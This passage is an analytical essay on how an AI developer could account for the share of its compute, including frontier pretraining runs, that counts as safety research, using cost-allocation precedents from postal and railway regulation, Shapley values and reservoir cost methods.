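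But the court reviewed only whether the Commission's choice was reasonable and reasonably explained, so its ruling does not establish that parcels cost only $30. It also accepted the agency's reading of unclear terms under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The Commission's method left nearly half of the Postal Service's costs in the institutional category. The law requires competitive products to help pay for that category, so they owe more than their incremental cost. A regulator who copied the whole postal system would charge safety research for its 5 units and for part of the run.

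Sidak, who filed a *Brief for Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* on UPS's side, objects more broadly that the Postal Service's cost measures treat competitive products as the last addition to a network built for letters, which makes the cost of parcels look low. He argues that this picture is out of date because the Postal Service now mainly delivers advertising, bills and, increasingly, parcels. Sidak has consulted for UPS for more than 20 years, as he discloses in *Making the Postal Service Great Again*, but the objection does not depend on who pays him. It applies to an AI developer if safety research was one of the reasons for building the model.

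The postal floor is also hard to measure. Sidak cites two papers that the Commission ordered in 2014 on how far its old method fell short of true incremental cost. One estimated the gap at perhaps less than 3 percent of variable cost, and the other at more than 20 percent of total cost. The estimates depended heavily on each author's assumptions about how costs change with volume. The floor for safety should be much easier to measure, because a developer can count the chip-hours of its safety experiments directly.

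Incremental cost was the lenient standard in the postal case because its low floor let the Postal Service charge less for parcels. The same standard would make it harder for a developer to meet a minimum safety share, because it would attribute less compute to safety.

### The Deutsche Post test

In its 2001 decision on Deutsche Post, the European Commission required a failure of both the incremental-cost test and the stand-alone-cost test before it would find a cross-subsidy. Haller, Jaag and Trinkner (2019) explain in *Funding Universal Services* that, under this rule, a service that does not cover its incremental cost may still not count as cross-subsidized if customers of the monopoly service pay no more than that service would cost alone. Swiss postal law also requires both tests to fail.

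The European Regulators Group for Postal Services (ERGP, 2019) explains the need for both conditions by describing harmful cross-subsidy as excessive prices in one market that pay for predatory prices in another.

Assigning none of the run to safety work is subsidy-free, but so is any other division of the run between the two categories.

The decision is also a narrow precedent. ERGP reports that, as of 2019, neither the EU's postal rules nor its competition law included a test for cross-subsidy. The major antitrust cases it reviewed from other industries mostly concerned predatory pricing and did not examine whether prices elsewhere were excessive, which is the other half of the Deutsche Post test.

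### Sorting compute by workload

Two proposals from November 2026 would have a similar effect on safety's share, but they are meant to help "pace" AI development, which means slowing it by limiting the compute companies spend on making models more capable. To enforce such a limit, an auditor has to know which compute counts toward it.

The workload log that Dean and Larsen propose would record how many chip-hours each job used. An entry for research and development would name the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, and the code and datasets. It would also link to any jobs or AI agents that the work started. When staff run a finished model inside the company, the log would record which model they used. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and people would classify the workloads.

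The published disclosure might appear every two weeks. In a hypothetical example, the company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and development and 4 percent on research and development with minimal capability benefits. Another 19 percent serves customers, 4 percent runs classifiers that check for misuse, and 7 percent is idle. The last 2 percent also serves customers, but Dean and Larsen count it toward capabilities because the company later trains on the results. This brings the capabilities total to 66 percent.

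They list "training more capable AIs" among the central examples of capabilities compute. A frontier pretraining run would therefore count entirely as capabilities compute, even if every safety team in the company later studied the model. Safety research would be assigned only the compute used in its own experiments, and not always all of that, because they count any workload with a capability benefit as capabilities work.

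Westover and Sheffield (2026) have the same priorities in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that companies can't escape by relabeling their work and that experts can apply without much disagreement. They point out that a company could satisfy all their criteria by classifying everything it does as capabilities work. But they prefer a narrower definition that exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", partly so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety. They suggest that if these exemptions prove too hard to police, dropping one or both would make the definition easier to apply.

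Their guiding rule is to prefer false positives to false negatives, because wrongly counting a harmless project as capabilities work does less damage than missing a project that speeds up AI progress. They also think it doesn't matter how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

These rules make sense for a cap. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. If a company could count half of each training run as safety research, it could meet the cap on paper while training the same models.

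The any-benefit rule excludes too much compute to be a good measure of what safety research costs. Suppose that 2 of the 5 units of safety experiments also reveal a way to train models more efficiently. The log would then show 3 units for safety, although the developer would have saved all 5 by closing the programme. Reassigning the other 2 units would raise the capability and product charge to 162, above its stand-alone cost of 160. The argument from causation supports charging safety research for all the compute it adds, whether or not the results help someone else.

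The same log could support other methods, because it would record which model each internal user ran. An auditor could use it to trace safety experiments back to the run they depended on. A company with this log could report safety's direct compute and, separately, the size of the runs its safety teams had used.

### When both users make the same argument

Capability and product teams can also deny that they cause the run, because the safety experiments would still need the model if product work alone stopped. Charging each category only its floor covers 65 of the 165 units and leaves the run's 100 units uncharged.

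The truck has the same problem. Letters, postcards and parcels each add $30 to the cost when the other two are already on board. The three floors add up to $90, but the trip costs $210.

Under the group test, the two categories together must be charged at least their combined incremental cost of 165 units. Charges of 5 and 60 fall 100 units short, so at least one category must bear part of the run's cost.

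If safety research carries none of the run, capability and product work must carry 160 units. That equals its stand-alone ceiling, so the charge is still subsidy-free. Capability and product teams might dislike the result, but they would carry the same 160 units without the safety programme.

The same defence would equally support assigning the whole run to safety research. Its charge would then be 105, the same as if it were alone. Strict causation therefore permits a zero charge but does not require one.

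Assigning safety work a zero share requires a difference between the run's two users. The obvious one is that the product business determines whether the run happens, while the safety programme only uses the result. A developer that lost all its customers and gave up on building better models would almost certainly cancel its next frontier run, but if it closed its safety programme, the run would go ahead.

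The argument about customers is a good reason, but it uses a different test from the incremental-cost calculation, which holds the remaining work fixed and estimates how much compute it would need. The argument about customers depends on what the developer would choose to do, and therefore on its motives and finances. Outsiders can audit chip-hours far more easily than motives. The answer could also vary between companies, since a developer funded by donors to study dangerous models might train one with no product in mind.

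The bounds alone imply that safety research should carry none of the run if an open-weight model would serve the safety researchers just as well as the developer's own. Safety's ceiling would then drop to 5 units, equal to its floor, so any charge for the run would exceed the ceiling. The incremental cost of capability and product work would rise from 60 to 160. How often this applies depends on how much safety research needs a frontier model.

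### Before and after the run

How much a developer can save by stopping an activity also depends on when it stops. Tye (1989) distinguishes fixed costs, which do not change with the amount a firm produces, from sunk costs, which the firm cannot recover after leaving a market. Before a pretraining run begins, its cost is fixed but not yet sunk, since the developer can still cancel the run and use the chips for something else. Once the run is over, the cost is sunk because the developer cannot recover the chip-hours.

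The next table shows the saving from stopping each kind of work at each of the two dates, assuming the remaining work continues unchanged and none of the direct compute has been used yet.

| Work stopped | Units saved before the run | Units saved after the run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety research | 5 | 5 |
| Capability and product work | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 165 | 65 |

The date makes no difference for either category alone, which may be why the argument for attributing none of the run to safety work seems natural. An interpretability researcher studying a finished model can truthfully say that the run is over and the next experiment will add only a few chip-hours, but a product manager can say the same about serving the next customer.

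The last row shows the problem with relying on that observation. After the run, stopping both kinds of work saves only 65 units, so charges of 5 and 60 pass the group test, and 100 units of compute that the developer used are charged to neither. The compute that can still be avoided after the run is the right basis for deciding what to do with an existing model, but not for an account of how the developer used its compute over the year, because it leaves out the largest item.

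The causal argument therefore has to refer to the time before the developer commits the compute. For a company that trains one model after another, that time recurs before each run. The cost of last year's run is sunk, but the developer can still avoid next year's, and over several years it could avoid most of its training costs by leaving the business. A calculation that covers the whole period will include the runs in the joint cost of their users.

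Safety's floor can also be higher when it is measured before the run. Suppose the safety teams ask the developer to repeat part of the run without certain dangerous material, so that they can compare the two models, and this takes 3 units that the developer would not otherwise have used. Before the run, safety's incremental cost is these 3 units plus 5 for experiments, or 8 out of 168 (4.8 percent). Afterwards, closing the safety programme would save only the 5 units for experiments, although the programme caused all 8.

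The argument for attributing none of the run to safety work therefore applies only to training that the developer would have done anyway. If safety researchers lengthen the run or request another, the same principle attributes the extra compute to safety work. This extra compute is easy to separate when it is logged as its own job. It is harder to separate when a safety team and a product team both wanted a change to the main run, or when the developer could not have released the model without the safety work.

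## The view that the whole run can count as safety compute

The case for counting the whole pretraining run as safety compute starts from the fact that a safety team may be unable to work without the run, even if the team adds no compute to it. If the developer had no other reason to train a model, the safety researchers would have to train one themselves. In the running example, this would allow attributing up to 105 units to safety research, which is its ceiling and 63.6 percent of the developer's 165.

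### Why safety research might need a frontier model

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the premise in detail. Anthropic believes that rapid progress in science and engineering is hard without close contact with the object of study. It accepts that this alone does not settle which models to study, because researchers might be able to learn what they need from small ones. It doubts that they can, mainly because large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes after sudden changes that nobody predicted. It also gives four more specific reasons:

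- The most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge.
- Researchers have to learn how methods and behaviour change as models grow, because their main concern is the safety of future models.
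- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to produce convincing evidence of it.

Suppose these reasons hold for the safety research in the running example, and the researchers move to an independent institute that has no customers and does not aim to make models more capable. They would still run their 5 units of experiments, but nobody would give them a frontier model. The institute would have to do the 100-unit run itself, so it would need 105 units in total.

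The ceiling could rise further if safety researchers need to compare models of different sizes. Suppose the developer also uses 10 units to train smaller models for customers who want a cheaper service, and the safety researchers study the effects of scale on those models. The institute would have to train the smaller models too. Safety's ceiling would then be 115 units out of a new total of 175, although its floor would still be 5.

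Few institutes could afford this. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That covers everything the company does, so a single run would cost much less. Denain and Wu's estimate of $500 million for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 is a closer guide to the cost of training, but it is two years old.

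Anthropic does not conclude that the run is safety compute. It sorts its research into three areas and places the work that generates its models under capabilities. The other two cover methods for making models behave well and research into whether those methods succeed. No published work appears to have applied the floor and ceiling tests to safety compute, so the step from needing a frontier model to counting its training as safety compute is an inference from Anthropic's premise.

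### How American regulators estimate a ceiling

The imaginary institute resembles the hypothetical railways used in American railway regulation. Companies have spent millions of dollars arguing over what these railways would cost. Many coal shippers, such as power companies, depend on a single railway, and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had to decide when a railway was charging them too much.

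Under one of its early methods, the ICC could find a rate unreasonable if it returned more than 7 percent on the fully allocated cost of the service. According to the Rate Reform Task Force's *Report to the Surface Transportation Board* (2019), a court rejected this as arbitrary and asked why the figure should be 7 percent and not 1, 21 or 45. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that the ICC then had no official guidelines from February 1983 until September 1985, when it adopted guidelines for coal rates that included a test based on stand-alone cost. The Surface Transportation Board later took over most of the ICC's work on railways and still uses the test.

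*An Examination of the STB's Approach to Freight Rail Rate Regulation* (2016), a report for the Board by the consultancy InterVISTAS, explains the procedure. A customer can challenge a rate only if the customer has no effective alternative to the railway and the rate exceeds 180 percent of the railway's variable cost. The customer must then design a hypothetical railway that could carry its coal at the lowest possible cost, as if any company were free to enter the market.

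The customer first chooses the hypothetical railway's traffic, which has to include the customer's own coal but can also include other customers' freight to spread the cost of the line. When Xcel Energy challenged its rates on the BNSF railway, 90 percent of the traffic on its hypothetical line was freight that would use the line for only part of its journey. The "stand-alone" railway in these cases therefore usually serves a large group, and its cost is a ceiling for the group as a whole. The customer can choose the group that best supports its complaint, so it does not have to test every possible group.

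Next, the customer writes an operating plan that specifies the tracks, sidings, trains, cars and crews. The plan must be realistic and provide service at least as good as the existing service. The customer can reroute some freight, but only if it shows that service would not get worse. It then estimates the cost of running the trains and of building the line, including the land, tunnels, bridges and signals.

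In the last step, analysts compare this cost with the rates. They project the hypothetical railway's traffic over ten years (twenty in the earlier cases) and calculate the revenue it would need to cover its costs, its taxes and a reasonable profit. They also project the revenue that the chosen traffic would bring in at the real railway's rates, and convert both amounts to present values. If the traffic would bring in more than the hypothetical railway needs, the rate is unreasonable. The Board can then lower it, though never below 180 percent of variable cost.

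Sharing the line requires an allocation formula, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary. When a shipment travels partly on the hypothetical railway and partly on the existing network, its revenue has to be divided between them. In early cases the division was based mainly on distance, with one share for every 100 miles or part of 100 miles and an extra share for the railway that started or finished the journey. The Board switched to a method based on average cost in 2006 and revised it in 2013. A hypothetical safety institute that shared its run with university researchers would also need an allocation formula, since its own cost would depend on how much they paid.

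A customer can also include too much traffic. Otter Tail Power lost its case against BNSF because one part of its chosen traffic was subsidising another. In *PPL Montana, LLC v. The Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company* (2002), the Surface Transportation Board tested the western part of the hypothetical railway separately for cross-subsidy and dismissed the complaint.

The two sides often disagree widely about the cost of building the line. InterVISTAS gives these figures for two cases, in billions of dollars:

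| Case | Customer's estimate | Railway's estimate | Board's finding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Xcel Energy v. BNSF | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Duke Energy v. Norfolk Southern | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

In both cases, the customer gave the low estimate and the railway the high one, as their interests would suggest, and the Board's figure was close to the midpoint. A twofold difference is striking for a structure made of familiar parts.

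The disputes are also slow and expensive. BNSF filed its opening evidence in the Otter Tail case in June 2003, and the Board ruled in January 2006. The Task Force reports that early cases required the regulator to resolve a few issues, while recent ones have required hundreds of decisions on conflicting evidence. The Board found in 2007 that a full case could cost a customer up to $5 million, and more recent cases have reportedly cost as much as $10 million. A Department of Justice page critical of the test says it has created a great deal of work for economists, as one court feared it would.

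The Surface Transportation Board's *Quarterly Report of Rate Complaint Cases* (2026) lists 30 outcomes since 1996 in coal cases that used the test, and some disputes appear more than once. The Board found the rates unreasonable seven times and reasonable seven times. Fourteen outcomes were settlements, and customers withdrew the other two complaints. The Board had no rate cases of any kind pending in the second quarter of 2026.

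Coal companies and railways nevertheless told the Task Force that they were generally happy with the test. The Task Force thought the theory was sound but worried that current practice gave "a sense of false precision". Among other changes, it proposed basing the calculation on the existing railway's assets and expenses. The Board already had a simplified test that does much the same, using part of the real railway with any inefficiencies it has.

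An AI developer could use a similar shortcut. It knows how many chip-hours its last pretraining run used, so nobody has to estimate a hypothetical run piece by piece. The logged figure would be too high if a better-planned run could have produced an equally useful model with fewer chip-hours. If the safety experiments needed only that one model, an auditor could still use the figure as a cautious upper limit, because the true stand-alone cost could not be higher.

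The requirement of equal service would be harder to apply in an AI case. A judge can see whether a proposed rail line would carry coal from a particular mine to a particular power station. It is much less obvious whether a safety experiment on one model would be as useful as the same experiment on another.

### Whether a cheaper model would do

The ceiling of 105 units assumes that no model obtainable with less compute than the developer's own run would support the experiments. Suppose instead that an open-weight model would serve the safety researchers equally well, and that making it usable would take 2 units, perhaps for adapting their tools to it and retraining it to behave more like the developer's assistant. The stand-alone institute would then need those 2 units plus 5 for experiments, so safety's ceiling would fall from 105 units to 7.

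The floor for capability and product work is the total minus what safety research would need alone, so it would rise from 60 units to 165 − 7 = 158. Its ceiling would stay at 160, because customers would still need the developer's own model. Safety research could then account for at most 2 units of the run, and capability and product work would account for at least 98.

More generally, if a substitute for the run takes *a* units of compute and *a* is less than 100, safety's ceiling is 5 + *a* and the other category's floor is 160 − *a*. So no more of the run can be attributed to safety research than the compute the substitute would take.

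An institute could also train its own model with less compute. Epoch AI estimates models' training compute and scores them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one number. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute.

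If the same ratio applied in the running example, an institute willing to wait six months could train a suitable model with about 9 units of compute, and the ceiling on compute attributable to safety would be about 14 units. The estimate of 9 units is probably too low, because developers can save compute by training on the outputs of a stronger model, and the smaller run then depends on someone else's larger one.

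The following table shows how strongly the bounds depend on the model that the research requires. All figures are in units of compute.

| Cheapest adequate model | Cost of the model | Safety's ceiling | Capability and product floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The developer's frontier model | 100 | 105 | 60 |
| A similar model from a later, cheaper run | 9 | 14 | 151 |
| An open-weight model that needs some adaptation | 2 | 7 | 158 |
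| An open-weight model that needs none | 0 | 5 | 160 |

Which row applies can depend on a single experiment. Suppose 4 of the 5 units of safety experiments would work equally well on the open-weight model, but the other unit requires the frontier model. The institute would have to do the full run for that one unit. It could then use the frontier model for all the experiments, so the ceiling for the whole programme would still be 105.

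If a developer splits the programme into two categories, the experiments that could use the open-weight model have a ceiling of 4 + 2 = 6 units, and those that need the frontier model have a ceiling of 101. Almost all of the run that the developer could attribute to safety research would then have to go to the second category, which is one fifth of the experiments. To count a large part of the run as safety compute, the developer would have to show which experiments needed the frontier model.

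### How far open-weight models trail

The most direct evidence on substitutes compares the abilities of open-weight and closed models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. In early December 2026, the delay was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

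Other tests give longer delays. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, used nine tests, two of them with private questions, and found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The lag probably looks shorter than it is on public tests because models sometimes learn from the questions during training.

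The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in that field at four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier evaluations. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks, but only as well as one from the previous November on longer exercises. Safety experiments that place a model in a simulated office and let it act for hours are probably more like the longer exercises.

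Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A safety team with very little compute can therefore study abilities that only the largest developers' models had a year earlier.

These delays weaken some of Anthropic's reasons for needing frontier models more than they weaken others. A method that works only on large models needs a model above some fixed size or ability, and open-weight models have probably passed many of the thresholds that mattered in 2023. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 152 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, which came out in the same month as Anthropic's essay. An institute that wanted to test Constitutional AI would no longer have to train its own model.

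The argument about dangers near human level also weakens once open-weight models reach the level at which a given danger appears, but nobody knows in advance what that level is.

The other two reasons always apply to the newest models. Researchers who want to know how a behaviour changes as models grow most need to observe the newest and largest model, and a comparable open-weight model becomes available only months later. The same is true if they want evidence that the newest model is dangerous. The delay hardly matters for some work, but a team that has to report before a model's release cannot use a substitute that arrives four months afterwards.

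A lag in ability is not enough to tell whether a finding about one model holds for another. Even two models with the same test score may have learned from different data and represent the same idea differently. If an interpretability team finds a feature linked to deception in an open-weight model, it cannot assume the developer's own model contains one. The only direct check is to repeat the experiment on both models. If the results agree over many experiments, the open-weight model becomes a more credible substitute for that kind of work, even if it is weaker overall.

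Anthropic's essay itself describes safety research that did not need a frontier model. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had found a mechanism in small language models that seems to explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Anthropic also planned to train harmful traits such as deception into small models to study how those traits develop, but said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. A frontier model would be worse than a small one for that research, so the stand-alone institute would have no reason to train a frontier model.

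Both examples date from 2023, and neither proves that a mechanism found in a small model works the same way in a large one. They do suggest that a developer could move some of its safety work to models that use less compute with little loss, but that other work concerns one particular model and cannot be moved. For example, a developer has to audit its own assistant directly, because findings about another company's model could not replace findings about its own.

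A low ceiling also depends on other companies' decisions. If developers stopped publishing strong open-weight models, the institute would again have to train its own, and safety's ceiling would return to 105 units even if the research stayed the same. The ceiling of 7 units also applies only to one developer's accounts. An industry-wide account would have to include the run that trained the open-weight model.

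### Motive and cost

A developer might object that these calculations leave out its reason for training models. In *Core views*, Anthropic calls the need for safety research on frontier systems a major reason for its existence. It also says that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and gave safety research priority over public release. A company with such a history could argue that it would have trained nothing without its safety mission, and that the whole run therefore counts as safety compute. Anthropic does not make this argument in the essay.

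The stand-alone cost C(S) is the least compute needed to produce a given set of outputs, whatever the reason for producing them. If the safety programme closed, the developer would still need the 100-unit run and another 60 units to give the same customers the same service, whether its founders wanted to prevent a catastrophe or make money. The lower bound on safety compute therefore stays at 5 units and the upper bound at 105.

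Including motives in the calculation gives absurd results. If the founders would have done nothing without their safety mission, then removing safety research would save all 165 units. Safety's floor would be 165, and the accounts would attribute nothing to capability and product work, even though those teams used 60 units that no safety researcher touched.

The company's finance director could reply that without customers there would be no money for safety research. By the same reasoning, all 165 units would count as capability and product work. Both statements could be true of the same company, but together they would account for 330 units in a year when it used 165.

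Anyone who charges safety research nothing because the product business decides whether the run happens therefore has to consider the founders' argument too.

Motives matter when they change what a company produces. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to train a model, uses the model only for 5 units of safety experiments, and does no capability or product work that year. Safety research is then the only category, so its floor and ceiling are both 105 units, and the whole training run counts as safety compute. If the developer starts selling the same model the following year, using 60 units of direct compute, accounts covering both years have two categories, and safety's floor for that period is 5 units.

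The same run could therefore count entirely as safety compute in a one-year account and only partly, or not at all, in a two-year account. Anthropic's early work on Claude was probably less clear-cut than this example, since the company classifies the work that produces its models as capabilities research. But a developer that reports a percentage should choose the period before it knows which one gives the better figure.

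### Why a ceiling is never an estimate

A charge of 105 units is within the bounds in the basic example, but that does not show that it is likely or fair. It would be equally valid to charge the whole run to capability and product work.

Other teams could also claim the whole run. In 2026 Anthropic extended its argument about close contact with frontier systems to research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society. If a team of economists needed the frontier model for 1 unit of experiments, its ceiling would be 101 units, but nobody would conclude that the developer had spent more than half of its compute on economics.

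The ceiling is also a poor measure of effort because it hardly depends on the amount of research. The table varies only the size of the safety programme.

| Direct safety compute | Developer's total | Safety's ceiling | Ceiling as a share of the total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 161 | 101 | 62.7% |
| 5 | 165 | 105 | 63.6% |
| 10 | 170 | 110 | 64.7% |

A tenfold increase in experiments raises the ceiling by only two percentage points. If the developer instead doubled the size of its run and kept the experiments at 5 units, the ceiling would rise to 205 out of 265 units, or 77.4 percent. The ceiling therefore depends mostly on the size of the model the researchers study.

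The railway regulators use stand-alone cost as an upper limit on rates. When the Board finds that a rate is below it, the Board does not raise the rate to match or conclude that the service costs that much to provide. In the PPL Montana case, it found only that the customer had not shown that its rates were unreasonably high. A railway can charge any customer less than the limit, and often has to if the customer could ship by truck or on a competing line.

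If an auditor overestimates the ceiling, the test allows some charges that it should exclude, and if the auditor underestimates it, the test wrongly rules out subsidy-free charges. An auditor who is unsure whether an open-weight model would be an adequate substitute should therefore report that safety's share is at most 4.2 percent if the model is adequate and at most 63.6 percent if it is not.

The distinction would matter under a rule that required developers to devote at least 25 percent of their compute to safety. In the basic example, a developer would need a safety charge of 41.25 units to comply. It could add 36.25 units of the run to its 5 units of experiments and still be well below the ceiling. But a developer with only 1 unit of experiments could also comply by counting a little more of the run. A regulator that accepted every charge below the ceiling would therefore require almost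 no safety research from a developer whose researchers needed a frontier model.

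## The view that safety work should carry part of the run

### The argument from benefit

Suppose the safety programme and the rest of the developer were separate organisations. Working alone, they would need 105 and 160 units of compute respectively, or 265 in total. By sharing one run, they need only 165. The case for attributing part of the run to safety research is that this saving of 100 units depends on both users, so both should gain from it.

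If safety research carries none of the run, its charge is 5 units, 100 less than it would need alone. Capability and product work is then charged 160 units, the same as it would need alone, so it gains nothing from sharing. If safety research carries the whole run, capability and product work receives the whole saving. Charging safety research 55 units would save each category 50 units. Young suggests testing a principle of fairness by asking whether parties with different interests would accept it voluntarily. A separate product company would have little reason to accept an arrangement that left it no better off.

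A zero charge for the training run also hides how much compute the research depends on. Two safety programmes might each use 5 units of compute for experiments, one on a model that took 1 unit to train and the other on a model that took 100. If the accounts leave out training, the programmes look the same size, although the second would be far harder to reproduce elsewhere.

Safety researchers use the model deliberately and could not do their experiments without it or a substitute, so it may be reasonable to attribute part of the run's compute to their work. They are like regular readers at a public library, whom the city might reasonably ask to buy a membership card even though it would have built the library without them. Benefit alone does not always create a duty to contribute, since people who walk home by the light of a shop window owe the shopkeeper nothing.

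### The "appropriate share" in postal law

American postal law imposes a charge of this kind. Parcels and other competitive products must cover their incremental costs plus an "appropriate share" of institutional costs. The Postal Regulatory Commission sets the share and must review it every five years, taking into account competition in the market and whether any costs are "uniquely or disproportionately associated" with competitive products.

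In 2007 the Commission set the share at 5.5 percent of institutional costs, based on what competitive products were then contributing. In 2019 it adopted a formula that starts at 5.5 percent and changes every year with measures of the Postal Service's market power and market position. UPS challenged the formula in court.

The Commission argued that it already attributed every cost uniquely or disproportionately associated with parcels, so the formula did not need to account for those costs separately. In April 2020, Judge Edwards, writing for the D.C. Circuit, found this reasoning inadequate and sent the order back. He pointed out that a cost might be meaningfully related to parcels even if the Commission could not reliably show that parcels caused it. Supporters of a partial charge for safety research need the same distinction, because safety research depends on the run without causing it.

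The Commission readopted the formula in January 2023. It explained that it had reviewed all of the Postal Service's costs and found no economically sound link between the remaining institutional costs and competitive products. The court accepted this explanation in March 2024, in an opinion by Judge Rogers.

The Commission had also considered setting the share equal to competitive products' percentage of all attributable costs. It rejected this method as too mechanical, because it would ignore the Postal Service's market power and the size of the parcel market, and regarded it as a form of fully distributed costing. In the running example, the rejected method would divide the run in proportion to direct compute, giving safety research a charge of 12.7 units. A share of 5.5 percent would give it a charge of 10.5 units, including 5.5 from the run.

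The 5.5 percent figure reflects what parcels contributed in 2007, so it has no special relevance to AI. The formula measures market power, which a safety team does not have. Sidak proposes instead that the appropriate share is whatever competitive products contribute when the Postal Service maximises its profit on them. This standard does not fit safety research either, which earns no revenue.

The postal rule shows that a legislature can require a contribution above incremental cost even when nobody can trace the extra amount to a cause. But Rogers noted that the law allows the Commission to eliminate the contribution and does not require it to divide all institutional costs between the two groups of products. A developer's compute percentages, by contrast, have to add up to 100, so its accounts need a rule that divides the whole run.

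### Averaging over orders of arrival

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is the cost a category adds, averaged over every order in which the categories can be added. Two categories have only two orders, so the value is the average of the floor and the ceiling.

| Order | Safety research | Capability and product work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety research first | 105 | 60 |
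| Safety research second | 5 | 160 |
| Average | 55 | 110 |

Safety research therefore has a charge of 55 units, or 33.3 percent of the total.

Sidak recommends this method for postal costs because the order in which a firm introduced its products may have little to do with what its network does now. In Sidak's example, a firm introduces three products that share most of their costs. If each product is charged only the cost it added when it was introduced, the first is charged 70 percent of the total and the third 5 percent. Their Shapley values are 30 and 35 percent, respectively. The third product added so little only because the firm had already paid for everything that product shares with the other two. By the same reasoning, safety work's share of a developer's costs should not depend on whether the developer hired its first safety researcher before or after it found its first customer.

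In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) recalls proposing in 1962 that firms could use Shapley's assumptions as accounting conventions for assigning costs internally. Assigning a share of compute to safety research is a similar problem, since a safety team is also part of a firm and has no separate income.

Young shows that only the Shapley value satisfies all four of the following assumptions. The charges must add up to the total cost. Two categories that affect costs in the same way must have equal charges. A category that never adds any cost must have a charge of zero. Dividing each type of cost separately and adding the results must give the same charges as dividing the total.

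In the running example, these assumptions imply that safety research carries 55 units. The last one lets the accountant allocate the run and each category's direct compute separately. Safety research adds nothing to the 60 units of direct compute for capability and product work, so it carries none of them, but it carries all 5 units of its own. Either category alone would need the full 100-unit run, and adding the other would not increase it. Both therefore affect the run's compute in the same way, so each carries 50 units.

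### The method from the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams

Engineers developed a similar rule for allocating the cost of dams. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, an account of the agency's costs and benefits, lists seven reports on how the agency allocated these costs. The latest covers 16 projects in operation in mid-1945. The agency said it relied on judgment, not on any one formula, but according to Young, Ransmeier found that it used a formula and then rounded the results. The formula was a variant of a proposal by Martin Glaeser, an economics professor at the University of Wisconsin. After further refinement, it became the *separable-costs, remaining-benefits method*, now the main textbook method for allocating the cost of reservoirs that serve several purposes.

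The method has four steps:

1. Charge each category its separable cost, which is the same as its floor.
2. Find the most that would be worth spending on each category alone. This is either its benefit or the cost of its cheapest alternative, whichever is less.
3. Subtract the separable cost from this amount to get the category's remaining benefit.
4. Divide the costs not yet charged in proportion to the remaining benefits.

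The table applies these steps to the running example, assuming that the benefits of each category are greater than its stand-alone cost.

| | Safety research | Capability and product work | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separable cost | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Most worth spending | 105 | 160 | 265 |
| Remaining benefit | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of the remaining cost | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Charge | 55 | 110 | 165 |

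The result matches the Shapley value, as it always does with two categories if benefits are high enough. The distance between a category's floor and its ceiling equals the saving from sharing, which is the same for both categories. The method therefore splits the remaining cost equally, and each charge falls halfway between the category's floor and ceiling, which is also its Shapley value.

With three categories, the rules can give different results. Using Young's cost figures for the dams, and again assuming high benefits, the engineers' method charges navigation $117.5 million, flood control $99.2 million and power $196.0 million. The Shapley values are $117.8 million, $100.8 million and $194.0 million. These differences are small compared with the range between the floors and ceilings.

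A lower benefit from safety research changes the charge more. Suppose the developer would have given up at most 45 units of compute to get the results of its safety experiments. The remaining benefit of safety research is then 40 units, while that of capability and product work is still 100. Safety research carries 40/140 of the run, or 28.6 units, and its charge falls to 33.6 units (20.3 percent). If a rule required 25 percent, the developer would comply with a charge of 55 units but not with one of 33.6.

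This makes the method vulnerable to false reports. Young warns that people have a reason to misstate their benefits when their charges depend on what they report. In a chapter of Young's book, Theodore Groves considers a firm whose divisions share a service such as computing facilities. He proves that no method can at once recover the full cost, lead to the efficient amount of the service and give every division a reason to report its true demand.

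Each party to a dam project would want to understate its benefit to reduce its bill, but a developer trying to meet a minimum safety share would want to overstate the benefit of safety research. The second step limits what the developer could gain, because raising the stated benefit above safety's stand-alone cost of 105 units has no effect. As long as capability and product work is worth at least its stand-alone cost of 160 units, exaggeration cannot raise safety's charge above 55 units.

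### Charges above the ceiling

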